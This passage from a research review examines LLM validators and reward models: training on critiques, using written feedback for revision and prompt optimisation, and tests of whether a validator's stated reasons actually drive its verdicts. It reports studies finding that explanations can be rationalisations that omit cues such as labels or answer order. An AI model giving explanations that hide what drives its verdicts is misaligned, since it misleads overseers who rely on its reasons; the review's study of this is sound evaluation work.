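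When the models rated how engaging stories were, however, the correlation between models fell from 0.883 to 0.810, while their average tau with human ratings rose from 0.303 to 0.380. The researchers suggest that the old guidelines had biased all four models in the same way. If so, some of their earlier agreement was on wrong ratings.

### Whether the inferred reasons are true

Reasoning that ends in the human rating may have little to do with why people gave that rating. A program that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match any given rating at least once in 16 tries 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A reasoning model does better than chance, but when its ratings of an item vary widely, one of them may match by luck. The human rating may also be the median of ratings from several people who had different reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues say that a match makes the reasoning more plausible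 but doesn't guarantee that it resembles a person's, and they didn't test whether it does.

Reasons can apparently be useful even when they are not true. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have reached it. Guidelines based on these explanations raised tau on all three tasks. For the correctness of chatbot replies, tau rose from 0.354 to 0.376, slightly above the original method's 0.370, although the average squared error got worse. For how engaging stories were, the gain was only about a third of the original method's.

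### Critiques compared with scores alone

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to write a critique of each answer before scoring it. The model first learned to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, then wrote its own critiques of the training answers and learned to score each answer after reading its critique. On RewardBench, it was 4.65 points more accurate than a reward model trained without critiques at 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points more accurate at 70 billion. Llama-3.1-405B also supplied the labels, so the validators learned from critiques by the same model whose verdicts they had to predict. A model's critiques might help less in predicting people's verdicts.

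Using Llama-3.1-405B's critiques in the last training step, instead of the model's own, lowered accuracy by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one. The small model was then about a point less accurate than one trained without critiques. Accuracy probably fell because a validator in use must use its own critiques, which are weaker than those it was trained to use.

*TRACT* (2025) also trains validators on reasoning they wrote themselves. It treats scores as numbers, so if the correct score is 5, predicting 4 counts as a smaller error than predicting 1. Across two models and four datasets, it did better than earlier methods trained on the same data.

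*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Critic-RM, which trains a model on its own critiques rather than a stronger model's. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score. The method discards preference pairs where the average scores contradict the human label, then either summarises the remaining critiques or keeps the ones the model ranks highest. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Llama-3.1-70B, trained in different ways on the same preference pairs.

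| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Mathematics and code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Ankner and colleagues' method | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

In this rerun, the method of Ankner and colleagues gained only 1.2 points over scores alone, compared with the 5.84 they had reported. Critic-RM gained 3.2 and 4.1 points, mostly on safety, whereas reasoning modes had shown large gains in mathematics and code and small ones in safety. Part of Critic-RM's gain may come from discarding pairs with doubtful labels, which could also help a model that writes no critiques.

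Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't always lead to much better choices. When Ankner and colleagues used their validators to pick the best of 16 answers, critiques raised the chosen answers' win rate by only 1.84 points for the small model and 0.89 for the large one.

### Learning from right and wrong judgements

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained Con-J, a validator based on Qwen2-7B that writes a rationale before each verdict. They trained it on pairs of its own judgements, one that reached the human verdict and one that didn't, using direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the first more probable and the second less. Con-J chose the better creative text 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a reward model trained on the same data. The differences in mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%) and code (70.1% against 69.4%) were not statistically significant.

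Training a model to imitate only the right judgements raised its accuracy only slightly, from 53.6% to 54.6% on creative texts and from 63.4% to 64.2% in mathematics. Right and wrong judgements contain many of the same phrases, such as "answer 1 has logical errors". Ye and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to imitate learns these phrases without learning when they apply.

For some of the training judgements, the researchers told the model in the prompt which answer to prefer, and it wrote a rationale for that verdict, much like the after-the-fact explanations in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. Without these judgements, accuracy on creative texts fell from 72.4% to 61.3%. One reason is that, without a preferred answer in the prompt, the model often gave the same verdict on every attempt, so the researchers could not get both a right and a wrong judgement.

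### Resistance to bias

Reasons may protect a validator from misleading patterns in its training data. Ye and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong. In some of the training pairs, GPT-4o either rewrote the correct answer in a more conversational style and the wrong one in a more formal style, or padded the correct answer with repetition. A validator could learn to pick the conversational or longer answer without checking the mathematics. In the hardest test, the researchers reversed the pattern, so this shortcut led to the wrong answer.

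One version of Con-J was trained without rationales and judged without writing them. On the reversed test, it did significantly worse than the version with rationales when more than 20% of the training pairs had the style bias, or more than 33% had the length bias. The two versions were about equally accurate on the ordinary test, so that test alone would not have shown that the rationales helped.

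Ye and colleagues attribute the protection to training, since a model that also has to predict a rationale can't rely entirely on a superficial pattern. Writing a rationale before each verdict could also explain the protection, because it may have drawn the validator's attention to the mathematics. Testing the same trained model with and without rationales would help separate the two explanations.

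### Rewarding only the verdict, or the reasons as well

Li and colleagues compared several training methods on Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, and Google's Gemma3-12B. They had 60,000 labeled pairs of answers, with human critiques for 12,000 of the pairs. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques (12,000 pairs) | 61.4% | 65.2% |
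| DPO | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Reward for the verdict and for matching human reasons (12,000 pairs) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Rewarding correct verdicts worked better than training models to imitate people's critiques, which made the smaller model worse than it was before training. However, the comparison favours the reward for verdicts, because that method used all 60,000 labelled pairs. The method that also rewarded human-like reasons did almost as well with 12,000 pairs, a fifth as many. The reasons may have replaced many labels, but a reward for verdicts alone might have done equally well on the same 12,000 pairs, and the researchers don't report testing this.

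EnGRICH extends human reasons to pairs without critiques. A second model, trained on the human critiques, lists the points a good critique of each pair should make. A verifier then counts the points that the validator's critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). A right verdict earns 1 point plus a bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. A wrong verdict scores zero, however good the critique is. If every attempt at a pair fails, the validator is shown which points it missed and tries again.

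Training with EnGRICH raised accuracy by 3.3 and 2.9 percentage points over rewarding verdicts alone, but only when the lists of points were good enough. When the researchers stopped improving the model that wrote the lists during training, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% it reached with no reward for reasons. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, wrote the first lists from the human critiques, so part of the gain may come from its knowledge.

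Alibaba's Qwen team reports a larger benefit in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). Validators rewarded for both their verdicts and human-like reasons did 5% better on average than validators rewarded for verdicts alone. When only verdicts were rewarded, the validators' reasons became less like people's. This matters even to a developer who never reads the reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues found in *R-Align* (2026) that how often a validator gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons helps predict how well it will work in training other models.

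### What training does to stability

These studies contain little evidence on stability. Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran their validators at temperature zero, which hides most of the variation between critiques. Feng and colleagues measured stability in SAGE and found that JudgeLRM, a validator trained by reinforcement learning, was less stable than its base model at 3 billion parameters but more stable at 7 billion.

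Averaging each answer's score over 32 critiques, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of Critic-RM by only 0.5 to 0.9 points. In Ankner and colleagues' study, averaging over up to 16 critiques helped only in mathematics and code, and by at most 0.70 points. These small gains are indirect evidence that either the scores varied little from critique to critique or most critiques shared the remaining errors.

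*ConsistRM* (2026) trains models directly for consistency, without human labels. It rewards critiques that resemble the model's other critiques, and performance fell when the researchers rewarded the least similar ones instead. This training may well make verdicts more stable, but it would reward a mistake the model makes every time as much as a correct judgement.

### Whether reasons save labels

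Measuring how many labels reasons can replace requires training on different numbers of examples, as Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) did in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. Their models answer questions instead of judging answers, but they were trained on the same kind of data as validators: pairs of answers with a label for the better one. A language model, usually the one being trained, wrote a reason for each label.

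One experiment compared ordinary DPO with a version that also trained the model to write the reason for a preference it was given. Training used between 1,000 and 12,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of a model that had not learned from preferences. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. With reasons, the model reached that rate with 3,000 pairs, a third as many, and exceeded 66% within the 12,000 pairs tested.

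The higher maximum win rate may partly reflect a change of style. The reasons often included praise for clarity and conciseness, and on Orca the model trained with them wrote answers less than a fifth as long. It also answered slightly more trivia questions correctly (35.7% against 34.9%), but that gain is far smaller than the gain in win rate.

Just and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why reasons should save labels. Let S be a question with its two answers, Z the preference, θ what the model has learned and n the number of examples. The gap between the model's error on its training examples and on new ones is then at most

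√(c × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η) / n) with reasons, and

√(c × (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)) / n) without them.

Here c is a constant and I measures shared information. I(θ; S | Z) is what the model absorbs from the questions and answers beyond the preferences, including irrelevant detail. With reasons, two smaller terms replace it. δ is the detail the model still absorbs when it has the reasons, and η is the irrelevant material in the reasons. If this makes the bracket a third as large, a third as many examples give the same limit.

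The proof assumes that δ and η are small and that the model can read the reason when it predicts the preference, whereas a validator in use has to write its own. The limit applies only to the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, so it can explain why reasons reduce the number of labels needed, but not why they would raise the highest accuracy a validator can reach.

Validators trained on reasons can also learn from fewer labels. Yu and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of their labels, and report that 10% was enough for Critic-RM to beat the reward model that gave only scores. With all the labels, Critic-RM was still 3.2 to 4.1 points ahead. Li and colleagues kept 60,000 labels fixed and increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Accuracy rose at each step, so the critiques added information that the labels lacked.

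With more data, it is less certain that training on reasons raises the maximum accuracy a validator can reach. Ye and colleagues used about 50,000 pairs each for mathematics and code, and found almost no advantage over a reward model. On creative texts, with about 120,000 pairs, they found a 3-point advantage. The amount of data therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether reasons still help.

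### When the reasons are wrong

Just and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad reasons. In one test, they shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to the wrong pair of answers. The resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original reasons, and lost 99%. In another test, they reversed the meaning of each reason, and the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%.

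They did not compare these models with one trained without reasons. But the model trained on good reasons beat the one trained on shuffled reasons by much more than it beat ordinary DPO, so the shuffled reasons were almost certainly worse than none. Shuffled reasons might harm validators less, because a model that learns to write irrelevant text may also start giving irrelevant answers, which mainly harms models that are meant to answer questions.

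Weak critiques can also make validators less accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a reward model received critiques from another model before scoring answers. For a validator based on LLaMA-7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy in mathematics and code from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%. The weak critiques also lowered accuracy on safety from 60.0% to 38.8%. They did much less harm to a larger validator with 35 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.9% in mathematics and code and fell by only about a point on safety.

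## Experiments that pass the validator's reasons on as feedback

A validator's reasons may be useful even if they don't change its verdict. A model that has written a faulty program can use the validator's comments to try again, and a system that improves prompts can use comments on past failures. Researchers measure this benefit by the quality of the revised work, not by the accuracy of the verdict. Naming an error has sometimes improved the next attempt a lot, but in several experiments most of the gain came from the verdict alone or from more attempts.

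### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. If it makes 15 independent attempts and a reliable program picks out any correct answer, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, without any feedback. A system that gives written feedback for 15 rounds and also reaches 79% has gained nothing from the feedback, even though its success rate is almost eight times that of a single attempt.

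A researcher needs four versions of the experiment (arms) to find out whether the reasons helped. All four should allow the same number of attempts and use the same checker to choose the final answer.

| Arm | What the model sees before it tries again | What a gain over the previous arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only the original task | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Pass or fail | Its earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | The value of knowing what failed |
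| First error | The same, plus one error | The value of locating an error |
| Full reasons | The same, plus every error or a full explanation | The value of further detail |

A comparison with a single attempt can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received error messages and failed tests for 32 programming problems, and all four did much better than on a single attempt. The researchers had picked those problems because models failed them most often. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so a second attempt without feedback would have solved some of the problems too.

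The reasons also mustn't give away the answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the simplest feedback is the sentence "The answer is wrong!", and the more detailed kinds come from the model itself or from a stronger one. Both see the correct answer while writing the feedback but are told not to reveal it. The paper finds that models struggle to make full use of such feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) argues for another control, giving different models the same draft and the same feedback, because otherwise one model may do better only because it started from a better draft.

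### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested all four arms on GPT-4. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the actions.

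GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each problem, with 100 problems per task. The feedback came either from a program that checks answers without error or from GPT-4 itself. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4's own verdict and critique | Pass or fail | First error | All errors | 15 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | Not tested | 28% |
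| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

On three of the four tasks, more detailed feedback from the program made almost no difference. Success fell from 38% to 34% in graph colouring and from 10% to 6% in Mystery Blocksworld, but with 100 problems such small falls could easily be chance. Resampling did about as well as feedback, and with 25 attempts it did better than any kind of feedback on these three tasks, solving 42%, 44% and 14% of the problems. An extra attempt also takes less compute than another round of feedback, because the feedback prompts contained the whole history and grew with every round.

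Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from enough guesses and a reliable checker. When they dropped the checker and took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 did no better than with one attempt.

Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion. Feedback naming the first impossible move and the condition it violated raised success from 60% to 87%, far more than chance could explain, while even 25 attempts without feedback reached only 72%. GPT-4 could apparently use this feedback to repair the plan. In Mystery Blocksworld the same kind of feedback didn't help, presumably because GPT-4 couldn't reason about the disguised actions. In the Game of 24, the feedback is only the value of the proposed expression, such as 12 instead of 24, which gives little idea of what to try next.

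GPT-4's own feedback made its answers worse on every task except Blocksworld, in large part because of its verdicts. It rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, accepting 4% of the correct ones and 7% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts on this task were still 72% accurate because it rejected nearly every colouring and most were wrong.

The critiques were unreliable too. They mentioned links that did not exist and made false claims about colours. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still rejected it. In the main comparison, GPT-4's verdicts always came with critiques, so the results don't show how much harm the verdicts and the critiques each did.

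### Later tests of how much detail helps

*GraphInstruct* (2026) made a similar four-way comparison, in which GPT-4o mini had three rounds to generate graphs that met a list of constraints. The quality score was 0.749 when the model tried again without feedback and 0.795 when it received only pass-or-fail verdicts. It was 0.802 when the feedback named the type of constraint that had failed, and about 0.810 when the feedback gave the expected and observed values for each constraint.

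The bare verdict produced three quarters of the gain, although the paper concludes that the richness of the error signal matters most. The plain retry had no checker, so part of the bare verdict's benefit may come from knowing when to stop retrying.

More detailed feedback helped somewhat with database queries. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), 61.0% and 90.7% of queries on two benchmarks were correct when the feedback did little more than mark them right or wrong. When the feedback also indicated the kind of mistake, these figures rose to 64.7% and 92.5%. The model also averaged more revisions with this feedback, 2.6 instead of 2.3, which may account for some of the gain.

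*FLARE* (2026) measured how much it helps a model to see a prediction of which line in its program is faulty. With the results of running its program, the model solved 50.3% and 53.8% of the problems on two benchmarks. When it also saw the predicted line, it solved 54.9% and 58.5%. The line still helped when the search budget was ten times as large, adding 6.9 and 10.2 percentage points. But the larger search without the line did slightly better than the smaller search with it.

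### Feedback from proof checkers

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five much newer models on 200 pairs of programs. For each pair, the model had to prove that both programs behave the same. It divided the programs into matching fragments and stated what holds before and after each pair of fragments. A checker tested whether these claims fit together, and cvc5, a program that decides logical statements, tested the claims that the model left unproved.

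Without feedback, 56.4% of the 1,000 proofs passed. When the models could revise their proofs using the errors the tools found, 79.7% passed. Claude Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%. GPT-6 Luna rose from 40.5% to 73.5%, and GLM-5.3 rose from 53% to 79.5%.

The study compares only these two procedures, with no arm for bare verdicts or resampling. The models with feedback also had other advantages. They could correct a malformed proof up to three times, write sub-proofs for claims they had left unproved, and submit up to three complete proofs, with only the best one counting.

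If every task were equally hard and each attempt had a 56.4% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 92% of the time without any feedback. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount. Only Opus clearly exceeded the highest success rate that three such attempts could reach (97.5% against 91%). However, 58 of its 200 first proofs were malformed, and it could correct that fault without any comment on its reasoning.

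The models recovered from 79% of failures caused by a wrong step, but from only 37% of those in which they had proved the wrong statement. The published counts imply that on about 70 tasks the first proof passed but the final one didn't. The sub-proofs may be the cause, since Wang and colleagues note that they can introduce errors.

An LLM validator would have missed some of the errors that cvc5 found. When the researchers asked the models to judge single claims from their own proofs and justify their verdicts, the models agreed with cvc5 98.8% of the time. But nearly all of the claims were true, and the models accepted 27 of the 411 false ones.

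In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used formal tools to check a model's reasons as well as its answers. The task was to find loop invariants, which are statements that hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. In one example, the model did not state that the counter j never exceeds m + 1. When the researchers said only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced one with the statement it was supposed to prove, which did not work as an invariant.

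The researchers' tool, LORIS, instead had the model write out its proof, then translated each step into logic and checked it. One step treated j as equal to m + 1 whenever j was greater than m. After feedback that quoted this step, the model added the missing limit.

This example suggests that a bare verdict can be too vague, but the experiments compare LORIS with two earlier tools that give counterexamples as feedback. With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of 2,300 runs (460 programs, five runs each), compared with 84.6% and 84.9% for the other tools. With GPT-4o mini, it did slightly worse than one of them (81.9% against 82.6%). The other tools also assemble invariants from partial answers, so the differences don't come from feedback alone.

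Li and colleagues report that feedback also made success more stable. GPT-4.1 solved 305 programs on its first attempt in at least one of five runs, and their counts imply an average of 4.1 successful runs per program. With feedback, it solved 445 programs, in an average of 4.8 runs each. For the reasoning model o4-mini, the average rose from 2.2 runs to 4.7.

Extra attempts without feedback would also have made success more stable. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. These figures also describe how reliably a model solves a problem, which is different from how reliably a validator repeats its verdict.

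The feedback in LORIS was not always right, because a language model translated the proofs into logic and sometimes made mistakes. In a manual check of ten runs, 90 of 108 steps were translated correctly. Still, a formal tool tested each translated step, so its feedback should be more reliable than an ordinary LLM critique.

### Rewriting a prompt from written feedback

Feedback can also help improve a prompt. In prompt optimisation, one model (the optimiser) reads a prompt and examples where the prompt failed, then writes a diagnosis and a new prompt for the target model.

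Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested whether such diagnoses depend on the errors. They gave GPT-4 either real mistakes by Llama-2-70B or fake ones, made by flipping the model's answers and sampling at random. The prompts based on fake mistakes did about as well as those based on real ones on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth, object counting.

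GPT-4's diagnoses were largely the same whichever errors it was given. On the counting task, a frequent diagnosis was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this. From the second round on, more than half of the diagnoses repeated an earlier one for the same prompt. On many tasks, a method that reworded the prompt without using any errors did about as well as the methods with diagnoses.

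The diagnoses were still somewhat useful. Ma and colleagues took prompts that had gone through one or two rounds of diagnosis and reworded them without further diagnosis. On most tasks, the best results beat those from rewording the original prompts. General advice about a task can evidently improve a prompt even if it has little to do with the errors.

Newer methods give the optimizer more information. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supplied the target system's score, a record of its steps, and text from the evaluation, such as error messages or the criteria an answer had failed. GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score over six tasks from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning from scores alone reached 48.9% with 24,000 trial runs per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for good instructions and examples, reached 47.8%.

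These methods differ in more than their feedback. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed its prompts. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, so it can develop several approaches at once. When Agrawal and colleagues had it always build on the best prompt so far, its gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to about 6, even though it used the same kind of written feedback. TextGrad, which also uses written feedback, barely beat MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 mini (59.1% against 58.7%).

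Written lessons can also be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, then 195. Most of the added text was lessons about individual tasks, and the prompt transferred badly to new tasks.

*MoMHa* (2026) optimizes the software around a model, including the sequence of calls to the model. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the optimizer received only scores, 34.9% when it also received a written summary, and 57.0% when it received full records of each example. The paper suggests that the summaries obscured which call had failed. Each figure is the best result of a search, so luck may explain part of the 6-point drop, but there is no sign that the summaries helped.

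### Written feedback against bare verdicts in drug design

In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) found a much larger benefit from written feedback when a model designed drug-like molecules. The model proposes a molecule, and software estimates how well it would bind to a protein and how closely it resembles a drug. The feedback covers whether the molecule beats the best one so far, its chemical properties, the binding results and similar known compounds. The model sees all the earlier feedback when it makes its next proposal.

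| Feedback | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Verdict and text | 9.91 |
| Verdict only | 8.17 |
| None; independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Text shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Here the bare verdict added almost nothing and the text added 1.74 points, whereas in *GraphInstruct* the bare verdict brought most of the gain. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that is told its graph is wrong can recheck the list of constraints, but it can't work out how well a molecule binds, so the text gives it facts it can't get otherwise.

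The result is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems, because the text also included measurements. The experiment had no arm with exact scores but no text, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the numbers. One protein accounts for nearly half of the 1.74-point gain, with a score of 10.62 with text and 5.86 without it. The results were also noisy. On two of three proteins, the model did better when the researchers shuffled half of the text than when they shuffled a quarter.

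The model used the content of the feedback. In 81% of 400 comparisons, an LLM judge found that a new molecule followed the real feedback more closely than shuffled feedback. Lee and colleagues also applied their method to prompts, where it did about as well as GEPA, but that comparison did not include a version that received only verdicts.

### Human raters who see a rationale

Reasons can also go to another judge instead of to the author of the work. Xiao (2012), in *Rationale Awareness for Quality Assurance in Iterative Human Computation Processes*, had online workers rate invented company names from 1 to 10. Some workers also saw a short rationale from the person who had proposed the name. Ratings varied slightly more with rationales (average standard deviation 2.53) than without (2.43), although Xiao had expected the shared information to bring them closer together.

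The rationales did not significantly change the average rating of the 359 names, but ratings varied significantly more with rationales than without (p = 0.001). Xiao suggests that people understood the rationales differently, so the rationales may have given raters one more thing to disagree about. Differences between the two groups of raters could also have caused the increase, since only 69 people rated names without rationales and 99 rated names with them.

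In a second experiment, Xiao checked the quality of the rationales between rounds of proposals. This time, the ratings varied less when raters saw a rationale. Xiao attributes the different result to the better rationales.

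## Tests of whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

Developers often read a validator's reasons to decide whether to trust its verdict. This works only if the validator gives convincing reasons more often for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Suppose a validator is right 80% of the time. If it writes convincing reasons for 90% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, a verdict with convincing reasons is right 92% of the time (0.72 / 0.78). If it writes them for 90% of both right and wrong verdicts, a verdict with convincing reasons is still right only 80% of the time.

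The second case is more likely when the validator has settled on a verdict before it writes, as GPT-4 did with Benjamin's books. Its reasons are then rationalisations of a conclusion it reached in some other way. Experiments show that validators' verdicts often depend on things unrelated to the quality of the work. There is much less evidence on whether a validator's own written reasons drive its verdict.

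### How the tests work

The basic method is to run a validator twice on the same item, changing one thing between runs. In a cue test, the researcher adds something that shouldn't matter, such as a label naming the kind of system that wrote a summary. If the verdict changes with the label but the explanation mentions only the summary's accuracy, the explanation has left out a cause of the verdict.

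Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put this formally. Let X be the texts, C the cue and r the verdict. The verdict is cue-invariant if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X),

and the explanation is cue-invariant if its measurable properties don't depend on C either. This is only a minimum requirement, because a validator could ignore every label and still give false explanations.

A more direct test is to change a name, a date or a conclusion in the reasons before the model gives its verdict. If the changed reasons support the opposite verdict but the model's verdict stays the same, the reasons didn't drive it. None of the studies below did this with the validator's own reasons. Two of them instead changed reasons that another model had written in support of an answer.

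### Labels on summaries of equal quality

Tapwal and colleagues tested five small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of summaries at temperature zero. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair. Two people compared 100 of the pairs. One called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties, so a good validator should have had little preference.

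The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the document. The researchers showed the pairs with no labels, with the intended labels, with the labels swapped, and with meaningless badges. In a final condition, they showed swapped labels, collected a verdict and then revealed the true labels. The table gives results for the ordinary prompt, in which the model gives its verdict before explaining it.

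| Validator | Chose summary 1, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges | Changed verdict after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but the models don't seem to have followed the labels' meaning. If they had, swapping the labels would have moved their preference to summary 2, but all five models still preferred summary 1. The paper's main text describes this result as showing almost no influence from the misleading labels, while its appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring.

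The reveal is also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 every time with either set of labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. It may have treated any correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. Asking the model to reconsider without new information would have tested this.

To measure rationalisation, Tapwal and colleagues looked at items on which the labels had not changed the verdict. They checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label favoured in that condition or to a description of the other label. The share closer to the favoured label was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 0.10 for the other three models. The researchers take the higher shares as a sign that explanations shift towards the labels. But the share would be 0.5 if explanations were equally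 likely to be closer to either description, so these figures mean little without a comparison with explanations written when there were no labels.

The paper also reports that explanations changed a great deal when the verdict did not, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Under the paper's formula, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, these figures would mean that the two explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible for two accounts of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines.

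Two other prompts were meant to reduce rationalisation. In one, the model had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, it had to write notes on each criterion with quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and then give a verdict. With Proof-Before-Preference, the models changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the reveal.

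The criteria prompt made the models easier to sway. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts favoring that summary rose by 9 to 14 percentage points with the criteria prompt, 4 to 11 with the ordinary prompt and at most 2 with the locked notes. With the criteria prompt, 48% to 70% of explanations also echoed the cue, for example by treating length as detail. The paper describes this prompt as asking for notes before the verdict, but the printed output format puts the verdict first, so the models may not have written any reasoning before they decided.

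The locked notes worked partly because they led the models to declare ties on 82% to 94% of pairs when there were no labels. A tie was the right verdict for most of these pairs, but a validator that nearly always declares a tie will resist every cue. The main experiment can't show whether the models would still recognise a clearly better summary.

### What happens inside the network before a verdict

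Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for where in a model's computation its verdict is determined. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers called activations. The researchers ran a validator on a pair of answers, then ran it again with the answers swapped. Just before the model gave its verdict in the original run, they replaced its activations at one of ten depths with those from the swapped run. If the verdict changed, the activations at that depth were enough to determine it.

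In the typical model, this first worked 58% of the way through the layers, and the verdict became readable from the activations at about 91%. Of the 39 models with both measurements, 34 showed this order. When the models scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, 90% to 100% of the way through.

These results can't show whether a validator decides before it writes its reasons, because the researchers read each verdict directly from the model's probabilities and describe no written reasons. A model runs through all its layers for every token, so "58% of the way" refers to the computation behind one token, not to a point in a written argument. A test for early commitment would need to check whether the activations just before the reasons begin already predict the final verdict. An appendix table lists about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which may come from such a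 test, but the entry is too brief to rely on.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's study shows that a stated verdict can leave out much of what the model has computed. In 89% of 400 combinations of model and benchmark, the small classifier they trained on the model's activations agreed with human labels more often than the model's own verdict did. Average agreement was 69.4% for the classifier and 57.7% for the stated verdicts. Some of this gain came from cancelling the effect of answer order, since averaging the stated verdicts over both orders raised their agreement to 62.5%.

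The classifier may also have learned shortcuts. On LLMBar's hardest comparisons, always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, their best classifier's accuracy there fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% it reached when trained on shuffled labels. The classifier brought almost no gain on JudgeBench and none on two tasks where models scored one answer at a time. The researchers add that the model may not have used the information a classifier can find.

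They also found some of the causes of position bias. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Explanations are unlikely to mention such a cause, and GPT-4's explanations of its choices between the two business-etiquette answers didn't mention one.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

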